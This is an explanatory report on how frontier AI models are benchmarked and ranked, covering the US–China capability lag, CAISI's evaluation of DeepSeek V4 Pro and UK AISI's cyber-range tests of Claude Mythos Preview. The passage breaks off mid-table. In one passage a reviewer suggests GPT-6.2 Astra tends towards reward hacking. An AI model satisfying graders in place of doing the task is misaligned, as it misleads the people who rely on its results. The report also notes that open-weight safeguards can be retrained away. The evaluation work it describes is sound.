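# Comparing frontier AI models with their rivals: benchmark results, national-security concern and what the scores say about risk

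## How models are compared, and why governments watch the comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers publish benchmark results when they release a model. Independent testers run many models on the same tasks and rank them. Governments cite the results when they restrict a model, test it or leave it alone. The models compared here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code. A handful of companies make the most capable ones: Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Muse) in the United States, and Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen) in China. The frontier is the capability of the best models at a given date.

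Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before it answers. An agentic model, or agent, acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. Most leading models now do both, but the two abilities need different tests.

HLE-Diamond is a reasoning test with 1,000 questions, revised from an older test called Humanity's Last Exam. The model answers one question at a time, and a second model marks each answer right or wrong using an answer key. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, allows one attempt per question.

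An agentic test more closely resembles everyday work. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, places the agent among simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other office programs. In a task of this kind, the agent might have to log a customer's complaint and alert the right colleague without changing any other record. The agent has up to 50 turns. A program then checks the end state to see whether the agent met the objectives and kept to the guardrails, which are conditions that held at the start and that the agent must not break. If the agent breaks even one guardrail, it scores zero on the task.

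The scoring rule alone can change a ranking. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported results on this test under two rules. With partial credit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, and the models listed behind it were Grok 4.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The stricter rule counts only tasks where a model completes every objective without a violation. Astra scored 41.6% under that rule, and the models listed behind it were two of Anthropic's.

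### What has to be equal

Two scores are comparable only if the testers held the conditions equal, and headlines about rankings seldom mention the conditions.

A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that provides its prompts, tools, memory handling and limits during a test. According to an announcement in the archive of the newsletter The Code, Artificial Analysis replaced the Terminus 2 harness with the more minimal mini-SWE-agent when it adopted a harder version of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. A difference between a model's results before and after the switch could therefore come from the harder tasks, the new harness or both.

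The token budget also affects scores. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and a cap on them cuts long reasoning short. Artificial Analysis allows non-reasoning models 16,384 output tokens and lets each reasoning model use the maximum its developer discloses, so budgets differ among reasoning models. Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. Artificial Analysis runs some tests three or five times and reports the average success rate of a single try. A tester who counts any success in five tries as a pass will get a higher score from the same model.

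Many models have a reasoning setting that controls how much work they do before answering, and changing it can move a model's score by more than the gap between rivals. On the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum setting and 35 at its lowest. The maximum setting cost about ten times as much per task. At its lowest setting, Opus scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model, at full effort. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same index only at maximum effort. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62.

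Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access rules that limit what users can get from a model, and a model that refuses a question scores nothing on it. Artificial Analysis considers this effect immaterial for its general index, but it would matter in a test of hacking or virology, where the questions that filters block are the point of the test. A leaderboard entry can also combine two models. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 in first place "with Opus 4.8 fallback", meaning that Opus 4.8, an older model, answered where Fable 5 did not. The public could not use Fable 5 at the time.

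Who ran the test also matters, because developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, accepts that developers may cherry-pick, and offsets this with its own test runs and with independent leaderboards that report results whether or not they are favourable.

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model's best performance through good prompts, suitable tools, enough tokens and several tries. A low score can result from a weak model or weak elicitation, and the score alone doesn't show which. For a government that wants to know what a determined user could do with a model, a score is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

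Contamination can inflate a model's score. If test tasks or their answers were in its training data, the model may recall answers it should work out. Testers guard against this with held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they keep from the public and from developers. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI notes that scores near 0% or 100% are poor indicators of which model is more capable. Artificial Analysis addressed saturation in CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, by discarding the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts.

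### One number from many tests

Individual benchmarks saturate and test only a narrow range of abilities, so analysts combine many of them into a composite index that gives each model one score. Two of these indexes come up often in arguments about how countries compare in AI.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Its current version, the fifth, covers nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Private tests, or tests with held-out answers, make up 60% of the weight, up from 45% in the previous version. The company chooses the tests and their weights, and when it changes them, every score changes.

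Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a statistical technique similar to the scoring of IQ tests. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model of any capability. Epoch estimates the difficulty of all the benchmarks and the capability of all the models together, from their overlapping results. A model needs at least four benchmark results to be included. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

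First place on the Intelligence Index changed hands twice within three weeks of the new version's launch on 27 October. Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook Carbon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable's score as 65. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was second, ahead of Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

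The measured gap with Chinese models depends on which ranking is used. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* uses the Intelligence Index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese retelling of an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced to keep one continuous scale over time. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, covers Arena, a site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, so its ranking reflects preference more than ability.

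| Scoreboard | Date (2026) | Leading US model | Leading Chinese model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 (best open-weight) | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index | late November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | Tom's Hardware |
| Progress Index | 3 December | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 (best open-weight) | HeadTopics |
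| Arena | 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1527 | Kimi K3: 1488 (22nd place) | IT之家 |

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight or, like Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, awaiting an open-weight release, so people often treat the Chinese gap and the open-weight gap as the same figure.

As recently as July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the top models almost equally, with Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57. By late November the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 18 points. Part of that increase is real, since the American companies released stronger models, but part comes from changes to the tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to the fifth version of its index, the gap went from 3 points to 12. The new emphasis on hard science and expert knowledge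 probably explains more of that jump than the addition of private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails furthest on HLE-Diamond (37% against 68%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% against 63%), neither of which is in the private part of the index. The private tests may also have widened the gap by exposing models whose developers had tuned them to public ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the usual gap too small.

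Averages also hide particular strengths. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model in the October release on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes security tasks, at 67%. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on office work that produces a finished document, puts it at 1856 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, each with a margin of error of more than 25 points. A government concerned about one dangerous skill therefore learns little from a model being 18 points behind overall.

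The most useful ECI figures are capability lags, which measure how many months earlier the frontier reached a given model's level. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags between four and 14 months. For open-weight models since January 2026, in data through May, it puts the average lag at four months and the gap at 8 points. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The four-month lag and the 8-point gap can both be right, because points convert only loosely into time. The frontier moves in jumps, and a model can match a release from four months ago just as a much better one appears.

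Raschka's method gives even shorter lags. He counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and most of the major open-weight models were two to six months behind. The method excludes closed models that developers keep from the public, so the lag behind the best model in existence may be longer. The "nine months" in the Tom's Hardware report is an estimate of how far the gap could grow if export controls on chips and new defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) slow the Chinese laboratories.

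### Three worries

A comparison between models can raise three worries in a government, and each needs a different number.

The most familiar concern is that a foreign rival is catching up, so the size of the gap matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the United States can slow its own AI development only by as much as its lead over China allows. The GovAI researcher Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian writes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet talk of China "catching up" continued, fed by impressions of Chinese strength in areas that often have little to do with frontier capability. Qian seems right about the missing threshold, because a lag of seven months cannot justify or rule out a policy if nobody has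 said what lag would be safe. But Qian is a little hard on the people who worry. Kimi K3 was three points from the top of a respected index in July, and someone who read only that table had grounds for concern.

A government may instead worry that a domestic model can do something no model could do before. Rivals' standing then matters little, except as evidence that the capability is new. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A model's position on an index does not show this kind of ability, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. First place is also a poor marker of novelty because the leading model changes so often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about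 a year from March 2023, and the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The remaining worry is that an open-weight model makes a capability available to anyone. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. This risk depends on the absolute level of the best downloadable model, and the lag behind closed models only helps forecast when the next capability will arrive. Epoch's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier on a separate index of hacking skill. Tom's Hardware cites what appears to be the same finding as a gap "in intelligence", omitting the useful detail that it covers only cyber capability. Half a year's lead in cyber capability may reassure an official who fears Chinese competition, but to one who fears criminals with a free copy,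 it means that anyone can run roughly whatever alarmed the security services in spring by autumn.

### From a score to harm

Between a benchmark result and an injury to anyone lie several steps, and a benchmark measures only the first: capability in a test.

A high benchmark rank does not establish how capable a model is in real conditions. In AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted knowledge-work test in the Intelligence Index, the agent works in a sealed environment with no internet access and has every file it needs. Real targets have unfamiliar software, alert staff and no answer key. Highly ranked models can also have weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra is second on the Intelligence Index, but at full effort it has a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that it guesses 59% of the time when it does not know a fact. Evidence from outside the test is therefore more useful than another point on the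 index. Such evidence includes the Firefox flaws, which were in software that people use, and the rise in disclosed software vulnerabilities that followed Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) treats that rise as a sign that AI is finding such flaws at scale, though timing alone cannot prove the cause.

A user can do harm with a capable model only by getting past its safeguards, and capability indexes don't measure how hard that is. Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including when users try common techniques for defeating refusals. Safeguards are a much smaller obstacle in open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the developer's filters.

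For harm to follow, someone must also want to use the capability, or the model must misuse it unprompted. Skill benchmarks don't measure how likely either is. thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very intelligent but has poor judgement about what its users want, and that it tends towards reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader instead of doing the task. This is one reviewer's reading, based partly on user reports, but the trait could make a model more dangerous without changing its benchmark score.

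Finally, the defences have to be weak. Attackers can't exploit a software flaw against anyone who has installed the maker's fix, and the same model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the maker first. If attackers could already do the job with other tools, the new model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, may be small however high it ranks. Even a model ranked twentieth can do damage if its safeguards are gone, someone is willing to misuse it and the target has not been patched.

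## DeepSeek V4 Pro: how a US agency arrived at "eight months behind"

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in late April 2026. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it within days. On 1 May CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), had put the lag at three to six months.

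By then Washington had worried about DeepSeek for more than a year, mostly for reasons that have little to do with test scores. The first alarm, however, was about performance. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed strongly against more expensive systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars amid fears that cheaper training would hurt existing business models.

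The government measures that followed were based on other concerns. Texas, New York, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices within weeks, citing data security. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models by distillation and using Nvidia chips covered by export controls. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties proposed that June, would bar federal agencies, with some exceptions, from using AI from China and other countries that the United States treats as adversaries, regardless of how the models rank.

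CAISI added capability results to the argument in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also warned that the models' weak security and censored answers could put developers, consumers and national security at risk. In November CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it about as good as GPT-5 at competition mathematics (93% against 92% on one set of problems) but far behind it on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises (40% against 74%). Kimi's answers also agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, against 7% in English. The censorship finding doesn't depend on how capable Kimi is, so it needs to be treated separately from the lag.

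### From answers to a capability score

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, draws on 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into software to find a hidden string. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software projects. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether it can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles about coloured grids. FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond contain expert-level science questions, and the other three benchmarks test mathematics.

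On the agentic tests, all the models ran in the same simple agent program. CAISI capped them at one million tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and at 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, with different kinds of token weighted differently. It ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
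|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly imputed) |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
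| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Capability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The capability score in the last row comes from a larger analysis of 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI calculated it by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing, because a simple average would make a model tested only on easy benchmarks look strong. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), this method estimates capability and difficulty together, but with a separate difficulty for each task.

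In the version CAISI chose, each model has one number for capability, θ, and each task has one number for difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The probability rises towards 100% as capability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as capability drops below it. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. More elaborate versions also let tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. CAISI preferred the one-parameter model for its simplicity and predictive performance.

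A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the record of which model solved which task. If only the strongest models solve a task, its estimated difficulty goes up, and so does the estimated capability of any model that solves it. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. In a separate NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for using explicit statistical models of benchmark results, because such models measure uncertainty better and estimate task difficulty.

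A capability score is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a model with capability θ has odds of e^(θ − δ) on a task of difficulty δ. Dividing GPT-5.5's odds by V4 Pro's odds on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so a given difference in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI reports capability on an Elo scale, named after the chess rating system, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%.

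The same 460-point difference produces different gaps in success rate on other tasks. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed 61% of the time, a lead of 51 percentage points. Where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, the formula predicts 99% for GPT-5.5, a lead of only nine points. An easy benchmark can therefore make two unequal models look almost level, even without cheating or contamination.

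The figure of fourteen is an estimate for single tasks, and dividing the percentages in the table does not produce it. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, 71% and 32% correspond to odds of about 2.4 and 0.47, a ratio of about five. Much of the discrepancy is probably because a benchmark includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can, which makes the difference between their overall scores smaller. The simple formula may also fit the data imperfectly.

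### From points to months

CAISI plots the scores of the leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and fits a straight trend line for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago the American line reached the Chinese line's current level. CAISI estimates it at roughly eight months. It also finds that V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

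A trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to deal with this. An analyst can count from the closest frontier model that scored lower, which overstates the lag, or from the closest one that scored higher, which understates it. The third option, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth trend lines to both series.

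The choice of comparison model can change the estimated lag by months. In data from Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI. That is between GPT-5, which scores 150.0 and came out on 7 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi was more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro's.

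CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scores near 800, the American frontier rose a little over 50 points a month between August and April, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. The margin accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of tests, which matters much more.

### Where the gap comes from

Most of GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro comes from three benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it leads by about 35 percentage points. On the other six, which are public, it leads by an average of four points.

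The contrast is sharper with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, eleven weeks before V4 Pro. In CAISI's figures, V4 Pro averaged slightly higher than Opus on the six public benchmarks but about 16 points lower on the other three. A tester who had used only the public six would have judged V4 Pro roughly level with a model less than three months old, so the eight-month estimate depends heavily on the other three.

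One possible explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to public benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects open-weight developers generally do, or that some of the questions were in its training data. CAISI's results only partly fit this explanation. CAISI describes two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated. But the widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges come from a training platform run by Arizona State University.

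The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model, also count against the tuning explanation. They are within seven points of V4 Pro's on all eight benchmarks for which CAISI has both results. OpenAI, an American company, had no special reason to tune its model for DeepSeek's chosen tests, yet the model also does well at mathematics and science and poorly on PortBench and hacking. The public benchmarks may simply be close to saturation, because GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on four of the six.

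V4 Pro completed only a subset of the hacking challenges, so CAISI used the item response model to predict the missing results from the ones it had. This is a reasonable method. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes work by Kipnis and colleagues, who used such models to reduce six benchmarks with 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. But the prediction assumes that one number describes a model's ability across all tasks. If V4 Pro is unusually good or bad at hacking for its general level, the prediction may miss part of the difference. Its exact match with GPT-5.4 mini on that benchmark, at 32%, is therefore weaker evidence than the matches elsewhere.

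Some evidence suggests that one number is not enough to describe a model's abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four axes of skill, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models, and partly because earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a second pattern in models' scores. A government that mainly cares about hacking would learn more from a hacking score than from θ.

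### Objections to the test, and CAISI's answers

Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps its tasks private. CAISI published a short description and promised a longer one. Keeping the tasks private guards against contamination, but readers must trust that the tasks are fair and the scoring works. ARC-AGI-2 offers some reassurance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which CAISI does not control, developed that dataset, and GPT-5.5 leads by 33 points on it, compared with 34 on PortBench.

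CAISI's main answer to suspicions of cherry-picking is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. If so, it could not have run twenty tests and published the nine least flattering to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's report contains no similar commitment. A suite fixed in advance can still reflect its owner's priorities, and the weights affect the result. Applied to the nine benchmarks in the table, CAISI's rule gives ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond a fifth of the total weight each, because each is the only test in its domain. PortBench gets a tenth, so the three tests with the widest gaps carry half the weight. GPT-5.5's average lead is 20 percentage points under those weights and 14 if every benchmark counts equally.

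The right weighting depends on what the score is for. A security agency has good reason to give hacking a fifth of the total, but a company choosing an office assistant does not. The suite also leaves out work that DeepSeek cares about, such as professional tasks in Chinese. In DeepSeek's own blind comparison on 30 of these tasks, V4 Pro did at least as well as Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases. A small test by the developer is weak evidence of general strength, but it shows how easily another choice of domains could have produced a smaller gap.

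It is also uncertain whether CAISI's setup drew out the model's full ability. To rule out a faulty installation, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA-Diamond, scoring 90% against DeepSeek's 90.1%, which is good evidence that the model was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond is a question-and-answer test, and two of the three wide gaps are on agentic tests, where the software around the model matters more.

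DeepSeek and CAISI both ran SWE-Bench Verified, an agentic test, and got different results. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI got 74% and 79%. DeepSeek used its own agent program, with up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens, and may have known better how to get good results from its model. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be low, and suggests its prompts, agent software and token budget as the likely reasons. American models lose points under its conditions too. GPT-5 scored 63% in CAISI's Kimi evaluation, against about 73% in Stanford HAI's report. Testing every model under the same conditions gives none of them special help, but the conditions can still suit one model better than another. This may have affected the V4 Pro results by a few points, though it would take a much larger effect to remove a 34-point gap.

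CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Someone who believes that V4 Pro rivals Opus 4.6 will object that comparing it with a small, cheap model hides most of DeepSeek's price advantage. CAISI says it excluded American models that were significantly worse on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, whose capability score is also close to V4 Pro's. That choice is sound if one accepts CAISI's capability scores, but if one accepts DeepSeek's table, CAISI should have used a much more expensive model.

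The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The agency does belong to a department with an interest in the outcome, and the announcement of CAISI's 2025 evaluation included a promise to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". But it isn't obvious which result that interest would favour, because a long lag makes American companies and export controls look successful, while a short one strengthens the case for tighter controls and more spending. The specific objections about weights and agent software are more useful than the general suspicion.

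### Why other estimates are shorter

Several organisations have measured the gap, and their results look further apart than they are.

| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro with closed models on standard reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | Leading American and Chinese models in five domains | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models on the ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
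| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford HAI | Best American and Chinese models in Arena votes, March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7% |

DeepSeek was more modest than CAISI's summary suggests. CAISI says DeepSeek's data show V4 Pro to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. The table in DeepSeek's report does give that impression. V4 Pro has the highest rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and nearly matches Opus 4.6 at fixing software bugs, but it trails GPT-5.4 by seven points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 18 points on a test of factual knowledge. In the text, however, DeepSeek places V4 Pro's reasoning above that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, and slightly below that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It bases its estimate of a three-to-six-month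 lag on this comparison.

DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro is three to six months behind, while the US agency estimates eight. DeepSeek's estimate is based on reasoning tests, where V4 Pro is strong, and its comparison doesn't include GPT-5.5, which came out at almost the same time. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article on the release, repeats the company's estimate but adds that the gap "feels further".

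Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% is the weakest measure of capability, because it comes from users' votes on Arena. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Expressing this gap as a percentage is meaningless, because the zero on an Elo-type scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave the votes the same but increase the gap to 8.4%. Converting the 39 points into votes is more informative. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

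That is a small advantage, the same 39 points as in mid-November, and for ordinary conversation Stanford HAI may be right that the gap has "effectively closed". But few Arena voters ask a chatbot to break into a program, so Arena scores barely reflect the differences that most affect CAISI's result. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues showing that developers can improve their Arena standing by training on Arena-style data.

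The Decoder contrasts CAISI's chart, which it interprets as showing a widening gap, with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. Both can be correct, because they use different tests and different scales. CAISI's scale follows odds, which have no upper limit, while the Intelligence Index averages test scores, many of which are capped at 100%. As models approach the top of a test, a growing difference in odds can appear as a steady or even shrinking difference in percentages.

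Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average lag of the best open-weight models behind closed ones, and it treats near-ties generously. Epoch recalculates the scores many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch instead requires the open model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. The figure does not include V4 Pro, which had no ECI score in the data Epoch used.

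Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models is close to CAISI's eight, although the two organisations used different tests and rules. In Epoch's data, which ran to December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Together, the estimates quite securely support a lag of four to eight months in general capability. CAISI's figure is at the long end because its suite gives much weight to hard tests and hacking. "Eight months" is therefore best quoted as an estimate for CAISI's five domains under its weights.

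### What a lag can support in policy

V4 Pro's lag counts against the argument that export controls are pointless because China has already caught up. R1 had convinced many people that China was catching up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds no evidence in V4 that Chinese firms are shrinking the gap. Every estimate of the lag in months supports the narrower point that V4 Pro had not reached the frontier.

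The lag doesn't show that the controls work, either. American companies also had a head start, more money and perhaps better data, and any of these could keep a rival several months behind. To credit the controls, an analyst would have to estimate how large the gap would have been without them. Epoch AI puts the lag at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and at seven months on average since 2023. The gap narrowed from its peak while the controls were in force, but it might have narrowed faster if Chinese companies had been able to buy any chip they wanted.

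Measuring the gap in months is more useful for planning. If American laboratories restrict a dangerous capability today, software makers and security teams have perhaps half a year before a Chinese open-weight model offers something similar, though the margin of error is wide. This forecast is more reliable for general capability than for a single skill. It is also based on released models, so Chinese models may be further behind unreleased American ones.

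Knowing how far a model lags helps little with procurement decisions. A federal agency that wants to summarise documents doesn't need a frontier model, and one eight months behind may do the job at a good price. The agency has more reason to care where its data goes, whether an attacker can manipulate the model and whether the model slants its answers. Some of these risks depend on how the agency uses the model. DeepSeek's app sends data to the company, but an agency can run V4 Pro's weights on its own servers, much as CAISI ran them on cloud servers for its tests. Doing so removes the most obvious data risk, but not any censorship or security weakness in the model itself.

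A ban based on poor performance would also lose its justification if DeepSeek caught up, just when more agencies would want to use its models. The device bans and the No Adversarial AI Act avoid this problem because they rely on data security and country of origin.

A lag also cannot show that a model is harmless. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, less than half of GPT-5.5's share, but its weights are already public. Kimi K3 later completed a simulated attack even though it still ranked behind its American rivals.

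## Claude Mythos Preview and the classified benchmark in US policy

Claude Mythos Preview, an American model, worried US officials because it could do things no earlier model had done, whereas DeepSeek had worried them as a foreign rival that might catch up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Selected companies and government agencies could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. Eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing security agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI hacking ability.

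The argument over Mythos drew on test results, reports from Anthropic's partners and a senator's remark about classified computer systems. The test results are the most reliable of these, and the most detailed ones come from Britain.

### The Last Ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, sometimes before release. It gave Mythos capture-the-flag challenges, the type of exercise CAISI had used on DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

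Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. UK AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It is called "The Last Ones" and imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. The testers place the agent inside the network, tell it to attack and leave it to find the route. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

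Mythos was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed every step in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three.

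| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
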